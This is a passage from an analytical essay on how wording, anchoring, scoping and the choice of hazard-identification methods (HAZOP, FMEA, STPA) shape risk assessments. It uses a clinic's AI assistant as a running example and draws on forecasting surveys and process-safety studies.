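The classic example of equivalence framing is Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between two treatments. In one version, the first treatment saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. The other version describes the same treatments by how many people die. With the first, 400 people die for certain, and with the second, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Most people then choose the gamble. All four options average 200 survivors. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*,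 describe the framing effect as "extremely robust".

Equivalence framing affects AI experts too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which some AI researchers gave the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and others gave the event's probability by a given year. Someone who answers "2050" to the first question should answer "50%" when asked about 2050. The two groups' answers were not consistent in this way, and earlier forecasting research did not clearly show which format produces more accurate answers.

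Scoping is mostly emphasis framing. A team that asks "How likely is wrong medical advice?" and one that asks "How likely is the assistant to harm anyone?" are asking about different events, so their answers can differ without either being wrong. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also asked about different events. It gave each participant one of three questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One was about future AI advances in general, one about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and one about the next 100 years only.

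The size of the disease effect therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of scoping. The scoping effect could be smaller, since two scopes ask different questions and some of the difference in the answers is correct. It could also be larger, because a reader can work out from "200 of 600 survive" that 400 die, but can't work out from "wrong medical advice" that a reassuring reply might keep a sick patient at home. The pruned fault trees are a closer match because they left out some causes entirely.

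### Calling something a requirement

Mohanani and colleagues tested a change of wording that could easily happen in a real project. They gave postgraduate students 25 desired features for a health and fitness app and an hour to design the app on paper. Some students got a list of "ideas", with entries such as "The system might measure calorie intake." Others got a list of "requirements", in which "might" became "shall". A second experiment compared the ideas with requirements sorted into five levels of priority. Judges who didn't know which list a student had received scored each design from 1 to 5:

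| Average score | Ideas (first experiment) | Requirements | Ideas (second experiment) | Prioritised requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.43 | 2.67 | 3.06 | 2.06 |
| Practicality | 2.52 | 3.48 | 1.94 | 3.12 |

The requirements wording made designs less original and more practical in both experiments. The experiments had only 42 and 34 students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

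Mohanani and colleagues suspect that the word "requirement" makes a problem look well understood and largely solved, so designers fixate on the list and stop exploring. Their data support only part of this explanation. Students rated the list as more important when it contained requirements, which helped explain why their designs were more practical but didn't clearly explain why they were less original. The students may also have been sensibly following instructions, since "shall" expresses an obligation and "might" doesn't.

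The participants in these experiments weren't looking for hazards, so applying the results to a safety scope takes some guesswork. If the effect carries over, a document headed "required hazards" would lead to more workable precautions against the listed hazards and fewer ideas about unlisted ones. That trade-off could make sense late in a project, when the list is sound, but not at the start. Mohanani and colleagues suggest reserving "requirement" for important features supported by ample evidence. A clinic could similarly mark "wrong medical advice" as established and the rest of its first list as provisional.

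### A risk of 2% or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare and distant events, found the largest wording effect on an AI risk estimate. In 2022, it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. It also surveyed the public. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the results in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

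Members of the public who were asked for a probability gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The institute then went back to the same people, showed them about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the median for AI became 600,000 times smaller.

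By comparison, the experts and superforecasters ended the tournament with medians of 3% and 0.38% for AI, about an eightfold difference. Changing the question's format changed the public's answer by far more than that.

It isn't clear whether the examples corrected the public's estimates or anchored them. People rarely have to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000 in daily life, so examples may help them say what they mean. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered as the answer. But when the institute removed the lowest examples in a follow-up survey, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant "the least likely option on the list", as scale distortion would predict.

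The comparison also changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show how much each contributed. Seeing the question again may have suggested to people that their first answer was wrong. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. People with settled views may well change their answers less, but even a thousandfold change would matter for a decision that weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability of a disaster.

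### A questionnaire with no place for AI welfare

Definitions inside a questionnaire can also restrict the answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and a rubric defined each level for ten areas of harm.

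One of the 24 risks concerned AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer harm. None of the ten areas of harm included AI systems as a possible victim. Experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate", which they found difficult. Several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a view of the risk's importance.

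The questions about vulnerability had a similar gap, because they offered only human roles and institutions. When the experts rated who was responsible for AI welfare, they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues reported the AI welfare ratings in the supplementary materials instead of the main charts. The risk was on their list, but the form gave experts no consistent way to rate it, and three rounds of revision did not fix that.

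The definitions may have affected the other ratings too. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, among other things. That works out to $100,000 per death, so an expert who thought mainly about money could rate a much smaller disaster as catastrophic than one who thought about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move individual risks across the 10% line.

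The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues cite probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from tournaments of this kind, compared with 21.5% for the highest-rated risk in their own study. The definitions surely explain some of this gap, but the participants also differed, and nobody randomly assigned the definitions. The Delphi study shows that a questionnaire failed for AI welfare, but it therefore cannot show how much the wording affected the other ratings.

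Adding detail to a question doesn't always help. Saeri and colleagues also asked about a scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, and kept its description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the experts. But without that detail, different experts may have imagined quite different precautions.

### Weakening a first number

A warning on its own seems to do little. Shepperd and colleagues describe a study in which a client admitted having no software experience, guessed that a project would take two months and asked the developers for a better estimate. The guess still strongly affected the developers' estimates. Choosing people who resist anchors isn't a practical alternative, because Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, found from more than 50,000 estimates that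 researchers can't measure this trait reliably.

Training is more promising. Shepperd and colleagues gave developers a workshop of two to three hours on biases in judgment, including anchoring. Immediately afterwards, the developers said either whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project or whether they had written fewer than 200, and then estimated their actual rate. The researchers compared them with developers who had answered the same questions in an earlier study without a workshop. They excluded developers from three countries to make the groups more alike, which reduced the sample from 410 to 272.

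Without the workshop, estimates averaged 93 lines after the high anchor and 19 after the low one, an anchoring index of 0.37. With the workshop, they averaged 38 and 13, an index of 0.12. The workshop may have lowered people's estimates in general, which would shrink the index even if anchoring stayed equally strong in proportion. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the high-anchor average also fell from 4.8 times the low-anchor average to 2.9 times.

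The abstract of the study gives a standardised effect of 1.19 for the anchors. The body of the paper gives 0.72 as the effect of the workshop on the estimates, though the abstract seems to present it as the anchoring that remained after the workshop. The researchers randomly assigned developers to anchors but not to the workshop, so differences between companies could explain part of the result. Other studies of bias training have found modest benefits or none, and Shepperd and colleagues think the benefit they measured may not last.

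Almost all the improvement was in estimates made after the high anchor, where the median dropped from 100 lines to 30. After the low anchor, the median stayed at 10. This may be because the workshop made people suspicious of flattering numbers, and a high productivity figure is flattering. For risk, a low number is the flattering one. If suspicion of flattering numbers caused the improvement, the same workshop could help assessors resist a colleague's low risk estimate. But if the workshop only works against high numbers, it would not help them avoid underestimating risk, which is the more dangerous error.

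Another remedy, known as considering the opposite, is to ask why the anchor could be wrong. Shepperd and colleagues report that this has some effect but comes nowhere near eliminating the bias, and that the same is true of introducing a more relevant number to compete with the first. Bystranowski and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of negotiation experiments in which the average correlation between anchors and outcomes was 0.5. The correlation was smaller when other numbers were present, but the difference was not statistically reliable. In legal experiments, a defendant's counteroffer seems to do fairly little to offset the plaintiff's demand. A competing number is probably worth having when it comes from good evidence, such as the rate of harmful errors at a similar clinic, but another guess just adds a second anchor.

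Teams can also prevent a colleague's number from influencing anyone by having all members write down their estimates before they talk. Suppose four assessors privately think the risk is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which averages 25%. If the most optimistic one speaks first and the others move 40% of the way towards that number, the estimates become 10%, 16%, 22% and 28%, which averages 19%. If the most pessimistic one speaks first, the average is 31%. The order of speaking alone changes the average by 12 points. This effect is hard to notice because the estimates now span 18 points instead of 30, so the team appears to agree more than it does.

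The tournament followed this procedure by collecting private forecasts before any discussion. For extinction caused by AI, the experts began at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%, and they finished at 3% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Collecting the forecasts first made the disagreement visible, but no comparison group talked first, so it is unclear how much anchoring this prevented. Private estimates also don't remove a bias that everyone gets from the same form. For example, the 272 experts in the Delphi study answered anonymously, but they all used a rubric in which an AI system could not be harmed.

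## Hazards that engineering reviews miss

Collecting private estimates won't reveal a hazard that nobody listed. Chemical plant designers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they developed ways to search a design step by step instead of listing whatever comes to mind. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, trace the systematic use of two such methods, HAZOP and FMEA, to the late 1960s. But they call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that neither method guarantees a complete list.

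HAZOP teams start their search for hazards from a flow, FMEA teams from a component, and teams that use a newer method called STPA from a loss. The starting point affects which hazards a team finds easily and which it is likely to miss.

### One assistant, three searches

The difference between the methods is clear from a single step, in which the clinic's assistant either answers a message or forwards it to the nurse.

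A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for departures from what the designers intended. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, describe a team that works through a plant diagram section by section. In the University of Idaho's outline of the procedure, the team combines a parameter, such as flow, with a guide word, such as "no" or "more", and then looks for the causes and consequences of that deviation and checks the existing protections. In a chemical plant, "no flow" might point to a blocked pipe. At the clinic, the flow consists of forwarded messages:

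| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing reaches the nurse | The link to the queue is down | Urgent patients wait and nobody knows |
| More | Far more messages than usual | Flu season | The nurse skims and misses one |
| Part of | A message arrives without its photo | A file-size limit | The nurse misjudges a rash |
| As well as | A message arrives with another patient's notes | Two patients share a name | A breach of privacy |
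| Other than | A message goes to the billing office | A sorting error | Delayed care |

Using five guide words, the team has already found several hazards that "patients, wrong medical advice" left out. But it may still miss the patient who stays at home after a correct, reassuring reply, because the clinic designed the assistant to give correct answers and so there is no obvious deviation. The consultancy Primatech lists another weakness of HAZOP, which is that teams can struggle with several deviations at once. According to Pasman and Rogers, it was clear early on that HAZOP represents human error and organisational failure poorly.

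In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists every component, the ways it could fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. The clinic's components include the language model, the rule for forwarding messages, the queue and the alert on the nurse's phone. The alert might not sound, or might sound so often that the nurse mutes it. An FMEA has a separate row for the phone, which a HAZOP team could easily overlook.

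The method is weaker at finding hazards that arise when every part works as specified. For example, a clinic might specify a rule that forwards any message containing the words "chest pain". If a patient writes that it feels "like someone is sitting on me", the message won't be forwarded and the assistant might answer with advice on posture, even though the rule, the queue and the phone all worked.

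System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. The clinic's team might begin with "a patient suffers serious harm" and derive the hazard "a patient who needs urgent care does not get it". The team then draws a diagram of who controls what. Doctors set the forwarding rule, the assistant decides which messages the nurse sees, and the nurse decides who comes in. For each of these decisions, or control actions, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe: someone or something fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For forwarding, this might give:

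- The assistant doesn't forward a message about a heart attack.
- It forwards so many trivial messages that the urgent ones get buried.
- It forwards an urgent message after the nurse has gone home.
- It forwards the start of a conversation but stops before the patient mentions the worst symptom.

The last step is to explain how each of these could happen. For example, the nurse may take an empty queue to mean that nobody is seriously ill, and so never check the assistant's answers. STPA is best suited to accidents in which each part works correctly but the parts interact badly.

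STPA still depends on which losses the team lists and what it includes in the diagram. If the team lists only physical injury, the procedure won't lead it to consider the lonely patient who writes every night. Nobody will examine what the assistant tells relatives if they aren't in the diagram. The team might identify a flat phone battery as a reason for a late response, but only if somebody thinks of it.

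### Twelve accidents and no denominator

Kaszniak (2010), in *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses*, used US Chemical Safety Board accident investigations to show where these reviews go wrong. Park, Bansod and colleagues (2017) give the counts in *A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios*. Of 46 reports the board published between 1998 and 2008, 21 were directly connected to hazard analysis. In nine of these, nobody had done an analysis. In eight, the analysis had not taken in lessons from earlier events. The remaining four fall under "no credible hazard scenario".

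The last label could mean that the team never thought of the scenario, or that the team considered it and judged it not credible. A facilitator could reduce the first problem with better prompts, but the second requires someone to challenge the team's judgement.

In accidents where there was an analysis, ignored lessons outnumbered missing scenarios by two to one. That ratio is based on 12 accidents, and reclassifying two of them would make it even. It may also be too high, because hazards that have already caused an accident elsewhere are known to be capable of causing one, so they will be more common in accident reports than among all the hazards that teams overlook.

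The figures can't show how often hazard analysis fails, because they include only plants that had a serious accident. Suppose teams analysed 1,000 plants with 200 hazards each. The same 12 cases could occur if the teams missed 1% of the hazards (2,000) and about one in 170 of those caused an investigated accident, or if they missed 20% (40,000) and about one in 3,300 did.

### How much a careful review finds

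To estimate the share of hazards a review team misses, researchers need to compare the team's list with a fuller one. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, built a fuller list by following a single Danish plant from its first drawings to its start-up. The plant separated methanol from another chemical, and the main danger was that methanol could leak and catch fire.

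The team began with a HAZOP of the drawings. It then did an action error analysis, considering what would happen if the operator carried out each step in the operating instructions too early, too late, on the wrong object and so on. Next, it spent 20 minutes checking the plant against a tree of accident causes drawn from about 2,000 case histories. Finally, safety checks took place on the plant itself as the company prepared to start it up.

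The team found about 200 significant hazards identifiable from the diagrams. The HAZOP and the action error analysis together accounted for 99% of these. Checks during start-up revealed about 20 more that nobody could have found from the diagrams, such as drain taps that would have splashed the operator with hot water. The desk analyses therefore found roughly 90% of the total.

This is a good result, but the team used several methods and went into more detail than a company normally would. The result is also an upper limit, because Taylor and colleagues assumed that they had found every hazard by the time the plant started. They called their account interim because only years of operation could test that assumption. They also excluded repairs, maintenance, the transport tanks and the tank that collects emergency releases, so a hazard during repairs would not have counted as either found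 or missed.

Taylor and colleagues defined completeness in two ways, as the share of hazards found and as the share of the expected loss found. The 90% is the share of hazards. If the 200 listed hazards each had an expected loss of $1,000 and the 20 others each had an expected loss of $10,000, the team would have found 91% of the hazards but only half of the expected loss. One hazard discovered late was very serious, because a single fault in the plant's controller could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel and release boiling methanol.

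Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, got a much lower figure by working backwards from 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which of the contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. The overall share was 55%, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and only 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and mistaken beliefs about the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

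The evaluators were judging analyses that nobody had carried out, and they already knew what had happened. Hindsight probably made the methods look better, since it is easy to believe that a guide word would have led to a cause that is already known. The evaluators also tended to count management factors as covered when a method would have raised them only in general terms.

Results also vary between analysts. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared independent analyses of the same object and checked two methods against other methods and against real accidents. The analyses produced much useful information but had obvious gaps. Suokas attributes many of the omissions to how people search when using these methods, which is more like following rules of thumb than running an algorithm. Park and colleagues also warn that experts with identical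 information may produce different results, so a team's list of hazards depends partly on who is on the team.

*Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models* (Taylor, 2025) gives the total number of plants studied, which the Chemical Safety Board's reports lack. Over 36 years, Taylor led risk analyses of 105 process plants and tracked what happened afterward. The plants had 82 major accidents, which killed 168 people. The analyses had predicted half of these accidents, which happened anyway because of poor safety management. Taylor attributes the other half to rare types of hazard that the analysts didn't know about at the time.

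Taylor's assessment was a self-assessment, and its two-way split has no category for hazards that the team could have predicted but didn't. Some of the second half may belong in that category. The first half is the more surprising result, because it suggests that even a perfect list would not have prevented about 40 of the accidents. Likewise, writing "delayed care" on the clinic's form does little good if nobody acts on it.

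### Where the hazards go missing

A review can miss a hazard because it lies outside the review's boundary, because nobody thinks of it, because the team dismisses it, or because people who know about it don't pass it on. These categories overlap, so their shares need not add up to 100%. For example, a start-up accident that has already happened at another plant is both outside the boundary and known elsewhere.

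Boundaries often include only normal operation. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, estimate that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. Their consultancy, the Process Improvement Institute, says that when its own HAZOPs missed a scenario, the usual reason was that the client hadn't agreed to a study of start-up and similar operations. The firm has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells longer studies, but Suokas and Pyy, who had no such interest, also found that maintenance errors were among the hardest factors to identify.

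A narrow boundary could explain most of the gap between Taylor and colleagues' 90% and Suokas and Pyy's 55%. Suppose reviews find 90% of the hazards in normal operation and 10% of the rest. If 56% of all hazards occur in normal operation, reviews find 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 10%, or about 55% overall. Nobody has measured that 56%, so the calculation shows only that the two results need not conflict.

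For the clinic, start-up is the week when patients first use the assistant, and maintenance includes the night when the supplier replaces the language model. An example of misuse is a patient using the portal to report a neighbour's collapse. The team could easily test the assistant for months without covering any of these. Taylor and colleagues found that the boundary of the analysed plant caused particular problems, and they advise choosing it by asking "What hazards are we omitting, and why".

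Some hazards inside the boundary don't occur to anyone. At the Danish plant, the residue foamed, so the drums couldn't be filled in one go, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that any analysis would have predicted it. Reviewers may miss other hazards because they are tired. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) describes a HAZOP of an offshore oil and gas project that took about 58 hours over eight days. Twelve people attended full time, spending about 700 person-hours to produce 46 recommendations. Practitioners generally agree that such workshops speed up as they go on. This can be harmless, since later parts of a plant often repeat problems that the team has already solved, but Taylor and colleagues also noticed that teams run low on imagination and patience towards the end.

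Dismissed hazards are harder to count. The Danish team had realised that a cooling unit could freeze and block, but decided that this wasn't serious because the water should be warm enough and a safety disc would relieve the pressure. In practice, the water was sometimes colder than expected, and blockages were more frequent than the team had thought. Keeping a hazard on the list but underrating its severity may be no better than dismissing it, as with the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

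Turner points out that workshop records are essentially minutes, which condense the discussion. If the scribe writes down only the hazards that the team accepts, a dismissed hazard leaves no trace, and an investigator may later conclude that nobody thought of it. The four "no credible hazard scenario" accidents are therefore weak evidence of how common dismissal is.

Information gets lost within plants as well as between them. In eight of the 12 accidents Kaszniak analysed, the review had failed to use earlier lessons, and AIChE's *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks*, a 2025 article by two consultants, lists poor documentation of previous incidents among ten common failings. Pasman and Rogers write that a plant's operators usually don't know what its HAZOP found, and sometimes have no access to the results. Operators who have never seen the results can't point out what is missing from them.

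The valve that could release boiling methanol is the clearest example. The four people on the Danish team met regularly and kept written records, and they had identified the general problem months before. But their note on an action sheet was ambiguous, and they had made some changes that reduced the danger, so nobody noticed that the worst case remained. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse the solution to a safety problem as carefully as the original design.

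The evidence suggests that reviews miss the most hazards by leaving them outside their boundaries, although the best figure for this comes from an interested party. Among investigated accidents where someone had done an analysis, unused lessons are the most common problem. Hazards that nobody thought of seem to be a minority in a thorough review of normal operation, but Taylor's follow-up links rare and unfamiliar hazards to as many as half of the major accidents. More brainstorming therefore addresses only part of the problem.

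### Adding a second search

Using two methods with different starting points helps because each can find hazards the other misses. At the Danish plant, the HAZOP led to 12 design changes and the action error analysis to another 23. Many of the new problems concerned operating steps, which the first review couldn't examine because nobody had written the operating instructions yet. This may be a common difficulty, since the NSW Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2023) places the HAZOP in the final design stage, before construction begins. A second list also lets reviewers estimate how many hazards neither team found.

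Printed prompts seem to help too. The Danish team had earlier reviewed a similar plant using forms with no list of causes. For equipment common to both plants, that review recorded nine possible disturbances, and the later one, which used forms with common causes printed on them, recorded 19. The team had more experience by then, so the increase can't all be attributed to the prompts. Taylor and colleagues also think that their standard form, which they had designed around vessels, tended to hide problems with heat exchangers such as the cooling unit that froze. People using the pruned fault trees similarly overlooked causes that had no branch of their own. Primatech also warns that HAZOP teams will probably miss important deviations if they work through a standard set by rote.

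The number of hazards a method lists is a poor measure of how good the method is. Park and colleagues mention case studies in which an alternative to HAZOP more than doubled the number of scenarios, which would be impressive if most of the extra scenarios were real. Taylor and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the share of listed hazards that turn out to be significant, and put it at about 90% for their own analysis. Pasman and Rogers report that only about 10–30% of the scenarios from HAZID, an automated HAZOP program from around 2000, were correct and useful. If the share is 20%, a list of 500 scenarios contains 400 bad ones, and a team that spends five minutes on each of those will waste more than 33 hours.

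The same caution applies to STPA. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, because systems now depend so much on computers and people's roles have changed. The example of the patient who feels "like someone is sitting on me" supports this argument. But Leveson developed STPA, and an example that suits a method doesn't show how well the method performs overall.

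A fair test would give equally skilled teams the same documents and the same number of hours, with some teams using HAZOP or FMEA and others using STPA. Outside experts would then merge the lists, remove the false hazards without knowing who had proposed them, and calculate what share of the remaining hazards each team had found. This would still measure only relative completeness, because the merged list would omit any hazard that every team missed. To find some of those, researchers would have to track the system in use, as Taylor did.

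### AI systems and AI assistants

Khlaaf argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI systems because engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. The clinic can replace a worn-out pump, but if the forwarding rule misses a description of a heart attack, a fresh copy of the rule will miss it too.

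This is a strong objection to giving the clinic's language model a failure rate as if it were a pump, but a weaker objection to using FMEA only to list what could go wrong with the queue or the phone. Khlaaf thinks hardware techniques of this kind belong inside an analysis of the whole system.

HAZOP has a different difficulty, since a team can't look for deviations until it knows what the system should be doing. Even the Danish plant had no single normal state. It moved through a series of steps, and the team had to study the operating instructions to learn what was normal at each one. An assistant that answers free text has to handle far more situations, and for many of them, such as a patient who writes only to chat, the clinic may never have decided what a normal reply would be. The HAZOP could still be useful if it forces the clinic to decide.

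AI can also help search for hazards. In the Stanford Health Care study, a language model helped expand the first list of errors in AI-drafted replies, but it drew on real messages, which a team doesn't have before launch.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes software that uses a language model to help complete an STPA and keep its parts linked. The developers tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers. Existing analyses are convenient to test against, but they leave out any hazard the human analysts missed. A model that finds such a hazard gets no credit, or even loses marks for a false alarm. Researchers could instead give a model the documents from before an accident and see whether it lists the hazard that caused the accident. They would need accidents that were not in the model's training data, because otherwise the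 model might just recall the answer.

Taylor's 2025 paper uses small language models for a narrower task, in which a program called Cassandra analyses the text of past accident reports and lets a team search them in ordinary language. This addresses the most common problem in the accidents Kaszniak analysed, which was that existing lessons never reached the review. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) reviews more than 30 years of using older automated tools and reports that combining them with manual work improved quality significantly and efficiency slightly. Those tools were hard to extend, and Elhosary (2024) still found that AI tools for HAZOP lacked a comprehensive knowledge base. Modern language models are trained on far more text than anyone could enter into such a database by hand, so HAZID's low accuracy is probably a poor guide to theirs.

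They may also introduce new omissions. If every clinic asks the same model for a list of hazards, the lists are likely to share gaps, and comparing them will reveal less than comparing the work of independent teams. A long, fluent list may also seem complete when it isn't, as published catalogues of AI risks can. Some hazards aren't written down anywhere. Pasman and Rogers recall that Trevor Kletz, one of the engineers present at the start of HAZOP, admired an early automated system but warned that a serious hazard can depend on conditions that are missing from the diagram and known only to someone on the team. For example, the clinic's nurse may know that her phone has no signal in the treatment room, but a model given only the clinic's documents would lack that information.

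## Affected people left out of the assessment

Only the clinic's nurse can tell the team that her phone has no signal in the treatment room. If nobody asks her, the team may also overlook what the assistant does to her own job. Assessors usually record a harm as a harm to someone, so leaving out a group removes every entry that depends on it. A table for the clinic's assistant, with a row for each group and a column for each kind of harm, shows how much can disappear at once:

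| Who | Health | Privacy | Work and money | Emotional wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient using the portal | Takes a wrong dose | Another patient sees their message | Pays for a needless visit | Comes to depend on nightly chats |
| Relative writing for a parent | Hurts their back following advice to lift the parent | Their own history ends up in the parent's record | Misses work to give care the clinic should have given | Blames themselves for a delay |
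| Nurse | Loses sleep over hard cases | Managers track her every reply | Answers for replies she never saw | Loses the easy, friendly conversations |
| Patient who only phones | Waits longer after the clinic cuts phone staff | A relative's message reveals their illness | Takes a bus to the clinic to get an answer | Feels unwelcome |

The clinic's first scope, "patients, wrong medical advice", covers one of these 16 entries. Considering more kinds of harm won't add the missing rows. If the team doubles the columns to eight but keeps only the portal patient's row, none of the eight entries concerns the nurse.

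The team might still notice the nurse's exhaustion, but only as a cause of mistakes that harm patients. If the clinic responds by making her check every decision twice, patients may be safer, and the team will record an improvement even though she will be more tired.

### How a group drops out of the problem

Groups often drop out of an assessment before anyone lists harms, when a team turns a broad aim into something a computer can calculate. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied this step through six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. One project aimed to find good sales leads for car dealers among people who needed a loan. A "good lead" has no obvious measure, so the team ended up using credit scores instead. Someone with a low score who could have afforded a car then counted as a poor lead, and testing how accurately the model predicted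 scores wouldn't reveal the mistake. A US health-care algorithm similarly used costs to stand for medical need.

Selbst and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five "traps" that can catch technical teams even when they are trying to be fair:

- Framing means modelling only part of the system. A team can test a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but judges decide what to do with it, and may follow it more closely for some defendants than for others.
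- Portability means reusing a tool where its assumptions don't hold, as when a rural clinic adopts an assistant that a city hospital tested on younger patients.
- Formalism means reducing a contested idea to a formula. A clinic might define fairness as equal accuracy in every language, although its patients also want a way to complain.
- Ripple effects are changes in the surroundings that the team ignores, such as the clinic cutting its phone staff once the assistant is running.
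- Solutionism means assuming that technology is the answer when the clinic may simply need a second nurse.

Both works explain how people can drop out of a project without anyone deciding to exclude them. Neither measures how often it happens.

### What developers list when asked

In 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS began asking researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) reviews 35 of the resulting papers. Some authors took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, and "harms" to mean obstacles to using the technology. Some saw harm only in war, government or mass disaster, and some worried about bad intentions among users but not among developers. Others did better by considering the effects on engineers and on society separately. The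 review gives examples instead of counts, so it isn't clear how common each habit was. Many of the papers were about general methods, whose eventual users are hard to name.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with people closer to a product. Farsight is a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. It shows them news about similar AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, affected people and harms. While designing it, the researchers interviewed ten Google employees. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms when writing such instructions, but none of the other six said so.

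The main study had 42 participants from a large technology company, half of them software engineers. They first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, harms that an email summariser might cause. They then examined a toxicity classifier using one of three aids, with 14 people using each: the full version of Farsight, a reduced version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide compiled from existing resources. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

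People who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms at the end than at the start, and people who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the increases. The average likelihood and severity of the harms showed no clear change. That result is weak evidence, because the raters hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

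At the start, most participants looked for ways the feature could fail. One said they had been thinking about "protecting the AI company". After using any of the aids, more participants began by considering who would use the feature and for what.

The full version of Farsight could generate many stakeholders for each use, including indirect ones who never use the system, while Farsight Lite showed one direct user. The full version did the most to make participants consider indirect stakeholders later on. Farsight Lite did slightly less than the written guide, even though it produced the largest increase in the number of harms participants listed. More of the Farsight Lite group had considered indirect stakeholders from the start, which left less room for improvement, and the groups were small. Still, a list of harms can evidently get longer without covering many more people.

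### Suggestions that widen a list and steer it

More recent studies also find that suggestions make lists longer, and some indicate that people then look mainly in the areas the suggestions cover. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, built a system in which language models play the stakeholders of an AI product. It can start with five roles, such as developer and regulator, and ask the model playing each role who else the product affects. Models playing the new roles then name more. The simulated stakeholders pass risks to each other and add their own. For a chatbot companion, a simulated parent raised the risk that a person relies on the chatbot so much that it hinders their social development.

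The researchers then gave a list of risks to 11 teams of young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds. Six teams got risks from the simulated stakeholders, and five got risks written by AI practitioners. The teams given the simulated stakeholders' risks went on to name an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. Both groups named an average of 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference came entirely from knock-on effects.

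The teams also named different kinds of risk. Teams that had read the simulated list named an average of 3.5 failures of the AI system itself, while teams that had read the practitioners' list named none. The practitioners' list may have narrowed those teams' thinking, or the simulated list may have broadened the others'. No team started without a list, so the study can't show which happened. It also counted and sorted the users' risks without testing whether the extra ones were realistic.

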